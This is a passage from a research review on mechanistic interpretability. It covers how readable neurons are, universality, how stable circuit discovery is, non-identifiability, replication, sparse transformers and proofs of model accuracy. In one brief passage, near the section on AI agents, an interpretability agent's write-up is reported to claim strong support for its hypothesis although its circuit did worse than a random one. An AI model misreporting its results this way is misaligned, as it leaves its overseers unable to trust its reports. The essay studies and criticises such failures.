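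The essay also contrasts these figures with the 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL that counted as interpretable in 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. Although the model is the same, the two studies measured different things. *Superposition Is Not "Just" Neuron Polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, mentions 5,203 neurons whose short machine-written descriptions captured more than half the variation in activation. These make up 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons, so the 2023 figure appears to count neurons whose descriptions passed a numerical test, while the 70% counts neurons that a researcher judged to have one main meaning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, makes the same objection to the comparison between 1.7% and 90%.

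Cammarata reports a more controlled comparison for image models. He retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. This suggests that architecture can affect how readable neurons are. It seems to conflict with the experiment by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in which people found none of eight newer image models easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Both results may hold, because those eight models differed in many ways and the units tested came from more than the last layer. But Cammarata relied on his own inspection, while the experiment collected thousands of judgements from outsiders.

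*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these blocks on each pass raised the model's error in predicting text by 2.9%. Most of the effect on the model's predictions therefore comes from the strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. This doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless, because different neurons are weak on different texts.

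AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to predict which passages would activate each neuron. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This test is lenient because random text rarely reveals that a description is too broad. In a more demanding test, the researchers simulated a neuron's strong activations from its description, and the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Unlike a correlation, this figure reflects whether the errors affect the model. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

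Some of the dispute disappears if we separate what makes a neuron fire from what it does when it fires. A neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so its contribution varies only in strength and sign. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes "John" more likely both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about John the Evangelist. The two topics are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect in both. Its existing automated description, which covers only when it fires, does not mention John.

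Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still fire on several unrelated topics, because the topics may come up on different occasions. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved generally represent related concepts. So neurons may be good units for describing how a model recalls facts, even if the description has to include many of them.

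*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a companion article by the same researchers, compares neurons with trained tools in practice. Neurons selected by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Because neurons need no extra training, they are a sensible baseline for methods that do.

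Nanda's other concern, according to Hindustan Times, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it, especially when its effect depends on which other neurons are active. The 2026 results don't remove this concern. They show that strong activations are often readable and that small groups of neurons are sometimes enough, but Shilov and colleagues leave almost nine in ten prompts without an explanation in even one layer.

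### Do the same units form again?

*Universality* is the hypothesis that separately trained networks form similar features and circuits. If it holds, researchers can apply some of what they learn about one model to others. Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for it, such as curve detectors that recurred in several image models.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) counted how many neurons recur across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random initialization. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in another. As a baseline, they compared neurons with random mixtures of the other model's neurons. Between 1% and 5% of neurons consistently had a counterpart. These neurons usually had clear meanings and belonged to a small number of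 families, such as neurons that respond to a particular token or to a position in the text.

By this count, most neurons in a language model do not recur in retrained copies, and those that do are easier to describe than average. This is a reason for caution about studies that present a few well-understood neurons, since those may also be the most likely to recur. But the count only matches single neurons with single neurons. Suppose one model promotes vowels after "an" with six neurons and a retrained copy does it with eight, each of which fires on a different part of the relevant text. The count would find no match, even though the behaviour and the group recurred. Running the search for communities on several trained copies of one model would show whether groups are more stable than their individual neurons.

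Learned features recur better than neurons in at least one respect. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on two separately trained one-layer models, and each model's features resembled the other model's features more than its own neurons. This may be compatible with the 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found within a single model, because a feature can have a fairly similar partner in another dictionary without passing a strict test for being the same. The two results also come from different models, dictionaries and measures.

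Even when networks solve a problem in the same general way, the details may differ. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks on operations from group theory, the branch of mathematics that studies symmetries. All the networks learned solutions from a single family that the researchers could describe completely, but which of those solutions a given network learned appeared to be arbitrary. An analyst who knows the family knows what to look for in a new network, but still has to examine the network to find out which solutions it learned.

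Another difficulty is that neurons split as networks get larger, much as SAE features split in larger dictionaries. Cammarata trained versions of his improved image model over a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. Training determines how far the neurons of a given network split, whereas researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary. Neurons are therefore a less arbitrary unit within one model, but a "car neuron" in one model may still have no single counterpart in another.

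## Whether two analyses find the same circuit

Retraining a network can change its neurons, so analyses of two separately trained networks may correctly find different circuits. But two analyses of one trained network examine the same weights, so if they find different circuits, the difference must come from the data, the settings of the method or the analyst.

### Resampling the data

Most fast methods for finding circuits score every connection on each text in a dataset, average the scores, and keep the connections with the highest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit found this way is an estimate from a sample, but that researchers seldom report how uncertain it is.

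They first measured how much a connection's score varies from one text to the next in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation was often close to half the average with exact patching, and often exceeded the average with attribution patching.

Suppose a circuit includes every connection whose average score over a dataset of 100 texts is above 0.95, and one connection's true average is 1.0. If its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average has a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05, and the circuit includes the connection for about 84% of datasets. If the standard deviation is 1.2, the standard error is 0.12 and the share falls to 66%. A circuit with many borderline connections will therefore change from one dataset to the next, even if no average moves very far.

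To see how much whole circuits change, Méloux and colleagues used the *bootstrap*, which builds a new dataset by drawing texts at random from the original one, so that some repeat and others are left out. They did this 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets of the same kind. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on the IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than tasks.

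| What changed | Mean Jaccard overlap | Inputs on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections when their overlap is 0.56, and 89% when it is 0.8. Circuits from the Llama models varied more than those from GPT-2 small.

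Méloux and colleagues take the table to mean that the general mechanism is more stable under rewording than the individual connections are under resampling. But the bootstrap is supposed to imitate collecting new data, so it is odd that the first two rows differ so much. The rows also average over different tasks, since nobody paraphrased the prompts for subject-verb agreement. The low overlap under resampling is good evidence of instability, but the comparison between rows is weaker evidence for their interpretation.

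Méloux and colleagues suggest that a circuit should have a mean overlap above 0.8, over at least 100 resampled datasets, to be called stable. They call this threshold tentative, and it has no deeper justification yet. The overlap measure also treats all connections alike, so a circuit could fail because its weakest connections vary across datasets, even if its strongest ones stay the same. They acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal this kind of stability.

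### Stable, but for which task?

A circuit can also be stable simply because the method would return much the same circuit for any task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are consistent within a task and specific to it. They used six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, and five models with two to four billion parameters. For each task, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples by taking the highest-scoring 10% of units. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

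When the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the circuits were consistent. With integrated gradients, the task's circuit covered a median of 89% of an example's circuit. But the circuit was hardly specific to its task, since ablating it lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With RelP, the other scoring method tested, the gap was 5.4 points.

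This is because the circuits contained mostly the same MLP blocks for every task. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. So a circuit of heads and MLP blocks could meet the 0.8 threshold without revealing much about how the model does addition in particular.

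The result was the opposite for individual neurons. Ablating a task's own neurons did 29 points more damage than ablating another task's, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up only about 4% of each example's circuit.

That 4% is still around 900 neurons, since the models have between 229,000 and 350,000 MLP neurons and the top 10% is at least 23,000. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, so each example's list may consist mostly of neurons that hardly matter, with a smaller group that recurs. Li and Subramani also found low reuse when they kept only the top 1%, but that is still more than 2,000 neurons. They found similarly low reuse with sparse autoencoder features in one model.

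Li and Subramani also compared the two scoring methods, and the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### 15,840 ways to look for one circuit

Méloux and colleagues also varied the settings of their searches. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, two settings for the IOI task produced circuits with an overlap of 0.07, or one shared connection out of 14. But all the IOI circuits in this comparison had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so their low overlap is poor evidence about whether circuits that do match the model would differ too.

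Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied far more settings at once, motivated by the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documentation that covers the system's general logic. If a provider bases that documentation on a circuit, a second competent analyst using the same model and tool should reach a compatible account.

Mahale pre-registered the study, which means that the plan and the pass marks were public before the main experiment began. The task was IOI in GPT-2 small, and every option came from a published implementation. There were seven ways of scoring connections, 22 combinations of ablation and corrupted text, two variants of the prompts and five random samples of them:

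7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 searches

Four measures of performance and three thresholds for choosing the circuit's size then gave 1,540 × 4 × 3 = 18,480 specifications. One way of scoring connections crashed every time, in the code of the library Mahale was testing, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file. The statement said whether the circuit lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. That gives nine possible statements. If n specifications out of N give a particular statement, the share of pairs that disagree is

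F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where the sum runs over the nine statements. Two specifications disagreed 73.2% of the time, in a setup where the maximum is about 89%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of specifications. The runner-up, from 28.5%, was "late layers, sparse", which places the same behaviour at the other end of the model.

Agreeing on a single setting in advance would reduce disagreement only slightly. If all analysts used the same measure of performance, the most influential of the seven choices, they would still disagree 59.4% of the time. Using the same random sample of prompts made almost no difference, so most of the disagreement came from decisions about method.

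Circuit size matters much more. It is an outcome of the search rather than a setting, and it ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. Mahale also built random circuits of the same sizes as a null model:

| Comparison | Circuits found by the search | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Only circuits of equal size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Equal size, and size left out of the statement | 27.1% | 38.2% |

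At equal size, the circuits from the search are more stable than random ones overall, so they carry some information about the model. The search looks worse than chance in the first row because that row mixes circuits of different sizes. A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 heads and MLP layers, so every such circuit gets the same statement.

The 27.1% is the fairest single figure for how often analysts would disagree about where the behaviour is located, but it averages over very different cases. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, which make up more than a third of the total, all led to the same statement. Among pairs of circuits of the same size with 2,000 connections or fewer, the statement differed between 34% and 58% of the time. These smaller circuits include all the ones a person could study.

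Mahale also reports that the median pair of circuits had an overlap of only 4%. The mixture of circuit sizes explains much of this low figure. A circuit with 10 connections can't have an overlap of more than 0.1% with one of 10,000, even if the larger contains the smaller. According to Mahale's counts, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs, so their overlap could not have exceeded 4%. Overlap between circuits of the same size would be a better measure.

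The statements may exaggerate the disagreement in another way. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand has important heads in early, middle and late layers. Which third of the model "dominates" such a circuit is a close call, and a few extra connections can reverse the answer. Some specifications also measure different things. One of the four performance measures scores the damage from removing the circuit, not how well the circuit works alone. Analyses using that measure almost always found a circuit, while those using the others often found none, so that measure accounts for 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%.

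None of this would help a regulator who receives two contradictory filings. Mahale proposes that a statement be considered fit to file only if a large enough share of the defensible specifications supports it. The lowest planned pass mark was 80%, but the most common statement had only 41.1% support. Even a much cruder statement, with just two possible versions, had only 73%.

The study is a single-author preprint on one model and one task. Mahale has pre-registered a repeat on Pythia-160m but had not run it as of August 2026. Until someone does, the exact percentages are best read as applying only to IOI in GPT-2 small. The finding that reasonable settings can lead to contradictory statements is better supported, because Li and Subramani found a similar sensitivity to method in larger models and on other tasks.

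### Different connections, same computation?

Two circuits with different connections may still do the same thing in the same way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that this often happens. They had models copy sequences, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict "D". The task is the same whichever words replace the letters, so they could use rare words in one dataset and common words in another.

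Researchers ran the ACDC algorithm on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They searched each model three times on each of five sets of words, four from different frequency bands and one mixed, and obtained 75 circuits. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. Repeating the search with new words changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands did, so the low overlap between bands is little evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

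To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the connections found for only one band and measured how much accuracy improved on every band. For example, if the connections found only for rare words raised accuracy by 50 points on rare words and by 48 on the other bands, the transfer rate would be 48/50, or 96%. The measured rates were between 81% and 97%, so connections that seemed specific to one band helped almost equally with all of them. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

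To check that their method could detect a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. The method found different circuits with different functions, which makes their conclusion more convincing. However, the circuits found with rarer and common words were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, those found with rarer words scored 92% on common ones, while those found with common words scored 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the circuits for rarer words being larger.

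Mahale considered this reply and rejected it, using measures of agreement taken from Bayat Makou and colleagues. The main one is *Cohen's kappa*,

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

where p is the share of sentences on which two circuits are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, but kappa was only 0.015. If the circuits were versions of one mechanism, Mahale argues, they should succeed and fail on the same sentences.

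The two results are compatible because they use different measures of sameness. If two circuits each get 90% of sentences right and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of sentences. That is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0. But the circuits are equally accurate, so a transfer test based on average accuracy would show no difference between them.

Kappa is also hard to interpret at both ends of Mahale's range. The least accurate circuits were right about 51% of the time, which is close to guessing between two names, and guesses are unrelated whatever mechanism produces them. The most accurate were right about 95% of the time, so kappa depends on the roughly 5% of sentences they got wrong, where a small disturbance from the ablation could change the answer. The low kappa shows that the circuits fail on different sentences, but it doesn't establish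 that they use different mechanisms to get the others right.

Applying the tests in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* to Mahale's circuits could help show whether they share a mechanism. The comparison should include only circuits of equal size that do the task well. If the connections that most of them share recover nearly all the performance, the choice of settings mostly adds noise around one mechanism. If the shared connections don't, and patching the same information into two circuits changes their answers in different ways, the two circuits probably compute the answer differently. Comparing logit differences sentence by sentence would also be more informative than counting right and wrong answers.

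Both sides could be right about their own experiments. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale changed what counted as a good circuit. Changing the words gives less reason to expect a different mechanism than changing the criterion does.

### When several explanations are correct

Noise is not the only reason why careful analysts may disagree. A network may have several circuits that explain its behaviour equally well, a problem called *non-identifiability*. An invented network with two inputs, A and B, shows how this can happen. Each input is 0 or 1, and the network should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has four hidden units:

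h₁ = ReLU(A − B), h₂ = ReLU(B − A)

h₃ = ReLU(A + B), h₄ = ReLU(A + B − 1)

The output is 1 if h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄ is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

There are 16 possible circuits. If we ablate the units outside a circuit by setting them to zero, six of the 16 give the right output on all four inputs. Two of the six, {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}, stop working if we remove any of their units. They share no units, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.

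The two pairs also suggest different algorithms. The first checks for "A without B, or B without A", and the second for "at least one, but not both". The second could also be read as counting the ones and cancelling a count of two. Someone looking for "at least one input is 1" can find it in h₃, which is above zero when that is true, or in the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₄, which is then exactly 1.

We can't decide between these accounts by collecting more data, because the table already contains every possible input. Both pairs would fail a test of completeness, since removing either one leaves the other running. But the whole network is the only circuit that is both perfectly faithful and perfectly complete.

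In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks that had learned Boolean functions, which turn zeros and ones into a zero or a one. The networks were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, several algorithms that matched one network, and several places in the network where a single algorithm fitted. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the number of valid explanations in that work grew dramatically with the size of the network.

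Non-identifiability is a different problem from the instability that resampling reveals. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* explains that non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data, whereas some instability comes from small samples or crude approximations and could be reduced. We would expect unstable results if several circuits were equally good, but instability doesn't prove that they are.

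An explanation can be useful without being unique, depending on its purpose. Someone who wants to predict the output of the invented network can use either pair of units and will never be wrong. But someone who wants to disable its ability to detect a single 1 has to know about both pairs, because ablating one leaves the other working. If an analyst reports only {h₁, h₂}, the report is true but would mislead anyone trying to change the network. It would also mislead a regulator who asks why the network gave an answer and expects one reason.

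### Independent analysts and AI agents

Direct tests of whether separate research teams reach the same account are much rarer than tests of settings. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe a case in which two peer-reviewed papers gave different explanations of small networks trained on operations from group theory. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda explained the networks through representation theory, which describes the elements of a group as matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) later explained the same behaviour through subgroups, which are smaller groups contained in the larger one.

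Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, later brought the two accounts under one framework. Lan and colleagues conclude that both earlier papers were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed. The conflict arose in tiny networks on a task that mathematicians understand completely, so peer review is unlikely to catch such conflicts in larger models.

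Lan and colleagues propose a review system that continues after publication. It has three parts:

- a public platform for replications, negative results, criticisms and partial findings that are too small for a paper
- guidelines that researchers develop from the discussions there and revise as the field changes
- a record of which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that a warning goes out if one of them fails

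They compare the guidelines to a standard in biology that lists what researchers must report about experiments on gene activity. One objection is that standards could discourage new methods, and they answer it by keeping the requirements minimal and open to revision. Another is that a method that works needs no further check, and they reply that someone still has to define what "works" means and measure it.

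The platform's weak point is participation, because checking other people's work takes time and earns little credit. It has no users yet. Lan and colleagues hope that public profiles of each person's reviews will encourage people to take part. A record of assumptions might have exposed the conflict over group operations sooner, but resolving it still took a new analysis of the networks.

The replications that exist often involve different methods as well as different researchers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes an attempt to recover the Greater-Than mechanism in GPT-2 small with a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of learned dictionary used to build attribution graphs. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found MLP neurons that together make years after the starting year more likely and earlier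 years less likely.

The Goodfire researchers trained a transcoder with 589,824 features and built a graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They selected the most influential features and checked how each responded to other starting years. They found features that promoted later years, without the laborious experiments of the original study. But one of the most influential features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, and could promote 62 even after 90. Another affected the prediction only when the starting year was 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. Others promoted even numbers or multiples of five, and had no clear counterpart in the original study.

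It is probably fairer to call this a partial replication, though Goodfire presents it as a successful one with some intriguing differences. The transcoder found features relevant to the task, but a feature that favours large numbers whatever the starting year doesn't compare two years, at least not on its own. Goodfire suggests that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit, which would be easy to check. It is also possible that the model uses many narrow rules and that the earlier neurons looked tidier because each one combines several of them.

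AI agents could make replications take much less work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tested a system of agents on six circuit analyses from the literature and compared its explanations with those of the human researchers. The system appeared competitive, but the paper warns against relying on this kind of comparison. A published explanation might be incomplete, as the IOI circuit is, and an agent that found a better one would then lose points. An agent might also have read the published explanation during training. The paper suggests instead comparing components by what they do in the model, which needs no human answer as a reference, but presents this only as a first step.

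An agent's report also needs checking against its own results. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) gave agents ten well-known results to replicate, along with open questions, and used another system of agents, MechEvalAgent, to examine the code and data as well as the write-up. In one run on the IOI task, the write-up claimed strong support for its hypothesis, but the circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than a random circuit. Someone who read only the write-up would have counted this as a successful replication. The speaker in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* likewise says that agents can already run the experiments, and that the bottleneck is reviewing and trusting what they produce.

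### What researchers should report

These studies lead to a fairly consistent set of recommendations:

1. *Resample the data.* Méloux and colleagues ask for the mean overlap between circuits from at least 100 resampled datasets, and for the variation in how well those circuits match the model.
2. *Show what the settings do.* They also want researchers to justify their settings, vary them, and change the strength of the corruption. Mahale would have researchers list the defensible settings in advance and report what share of them supports the published claim, including how many gave no circuit at all.
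3. *Compare circuits of equal size.* Mahale found three results that changed substantially, or even reversed, once size was held fixed.
4. *Test the circuit elsewhere.* Li and Subramani recommend ablating it on other tasks to see whether it is specific. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running it on other kinds of input before concluding that two circuits work differently.
5. *Keep only the chosen connections.* Some evaluations leave on every output of any component that appears in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.
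6. *Include the failures.* Lan and colleagues ask for null models, randomly chosen examples and negative cases.

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest publishing only the connections that most searches select, rather than the circuit from a single search. This raised accuracy by about five points in their experiments. Méloux and colleagues hope that methods will eventually produce a range of possible circuits with a probability for each.

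The compute needed to repeat an analysis depends heavily on the method. With attribution patching, a hundred repeats are practical. The 75 ACDC circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten each, so 100 resamples of a single circuit would take around 1,000. Researchers who use slower methods will probably manage only a handful of repeats, which give a much rougher estimate of how stable their circuit is.

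## Checking against known answers and proofs

Analysts who agree on a circuit can all be wrong about it, so they also need a test that the circuit could fail. Olah and colleagues proposed testing a circuit by predicting what an edit to its weights will do.

A successful prediction is stronger evidence when it is more specific. Many accounts of a circuit predict that damaging it will make the network worse at recognising dogs, but few predict how much worse, or which other animals the network will still recognise as well as before.

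Each such test covers only a tiny part of a network. Olah and colleagues therefore also assume that, with enough effort, people could break down statements about a whole model's behaviour into statements about circuits. If they are right, verified circuits could be a foundation for knowledge about the model. This assumption is much harder to test than a claim about one circuit.

### Planted circuits

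Researchers can test a circuit-finding method on a network whose circuit they chose themselves. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, makes such networks by calculating the weights a transformer (the kind of network behind GPT-2 and other language models) needs to carry out a short program. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations match those of a transformer. Each step of the program has a known place in the network, so the researchers know which connections the method should find.

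Miller and colleagues found that search methods can recover such circuits perfectly if the ablations match. But compiled networks are unusually tidy. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) point out that their readability comes from the compiler, not from training. The compiler normally gives each variable its own direction and doesn't add the backup heads or polysemantic neurons that make GPT-2 small difficult to analyze.

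InterpBench, from 2024, is a collection of small transformers trained with an objective that forces a chosen circuit on them. The training procedure patches an activation with its value on another input and adjusts the weights until the output changes as it would in the program the circuit implements. It also penalises any effect from components outside the circuit. The weights are learned, as in an ordinary model, but the penalty discourages the kind of redundancy that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

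A method that fails on a planted circuit is unlikely to be reliable on anything harder. Success is weaker evidence that the method will be reliable on ordinary models, because they aren't designed to have a single right answer and may contain several circuits for one behaviour.

### Networks trained to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make the networks themselves easier to check. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. With so few connections per neuron, a concept can't easily be spread across many neurons, and a person can follow each connection.

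Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when every activation outside it was replaced with its average over the training data. The circuits from sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those from ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

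Gao and colleagues traced the circuit for quotation marks in full. It has 12 nodes (neurons, attention channels, and points where these read from or write to the residual stream) and nine connections. It works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
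2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

Another circuit decides whether a list in Python should end with one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this account is right, the model should close too few brackets when the text is long, because the extra tokens lower the average. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both lists. The same two brackets among 40 tokens give 0.05, and the model should close only one.

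The model did make this mistake on long lists. Gao and colleagues also made it close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. These tests change the input instead of the weights, but they meet the standard Olah and colleagues set, because the circuit implied a specific error that might not have occurred. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists, which suggests that they may use a similar average.

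The evidence comes from favourable cases. The researchers closely studied three circuits, which they chose because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. They removed some leftover components by hand. They also concede that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce models that rival the most capable ones.

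To study a dense model, researchers trained a sparse one alongside it, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output the other type. A similar edit for colons at the end of a line had a weaker effect. So the sparse model can help find a signal that controls the dense one. This does not establish that both models compute the signal in the same way, because training pushed their activations to match but left their weights different.

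### Proving how often a model is right

Every test described so far uses a sample of inputs, but a proof can cover all of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed this for a very simple task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models get 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs right.

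The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.44 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. If the input is 20, 20, 20, 21, the 21 gets 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or 53%, of the attention, and the three 20s split the rest.

Gross and colleagues wanted a *lower bound*, a number that the model's accuracy is guaranteed not to fall below. Their proofs have two parts. The first is a theorem that a particular program, given the weights of any model of this design, returns a number no higher than the model's true accuracy. The second is a run of that program on one model. The theorem is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation in the run.

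They compared 102 ways of doing this, which fall into three groups:

1. *Try every input.* This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model.
2. *Separate the paths through the model.* The head's output is a weighted average of what it reads. An input that mixes several smaller numbers therefore falls between simpler inputs that repeat just one of them. If the model gets the simpler inputs right, it must also get the mixture right. The program only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.
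3. *Use the whole explanation.* The program treats all numbers well below the largest as a group and assumes the worst about them. It can also replace parts of the model with simple approximations, as long as it allows for the largest error they could cause.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.9% | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion |
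| Separate paths | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| The same, with cruder sums | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The operations and dimensions are rounded to the nearest power of two. The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to look up to fully describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions were right.

The last two rows differ in how they combine worst cases. Suppose two parts of a model contribute to the right answer's lead over its rivals. When the largest number is small, the first part adds 10 and the second adds between −1 and 1. When it is large, the first adds 0 and the second adds between 9 and 11. The lead is always at least 9, but taking the worst case for each part separately gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1, which is too low to prove that the right answer wins. Someone who knows how the second part depends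 on the largest number can add its average in each case to the first part, which gives 10 both times, and then subtract the worst deviation of 1 to get a lower bound of 9.

A short proof with a good bound is a measure of understanding. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes one line, and trying every input takes only enough compute, so neither requires understanding the model. To get a good bound from a short calculation, a researcher has to know which parts of the full calculation can be left out. A wrong explanation gives a poor bound rather than a false guarantee, because the proof assumes the worst about whatever is left unexplained. Ablation with averages is a less strict test, since an average may happen to supply what the explanation missed.

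Gross and colleagues found some evidence that better explanations give better bounds. Some of their proofs treat the head's attention as a single pattern that depends only on the size of the number. Among proofs of the same type, the bounds tended to be tighter for models that fitted this pattern more closely. The relationship was loose, accounting for only 41% of the variation in the bound even in the clearest case.

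Proofs can also help choose between rival explanations. Wu and colleagues turned their own explanation of group-operation networks and earlier ones into proofs. Their explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs. Comparing proofs this way is more objective than asking reviewers which explanation sounds better, but the best of the explanations compared may still be incomplete.

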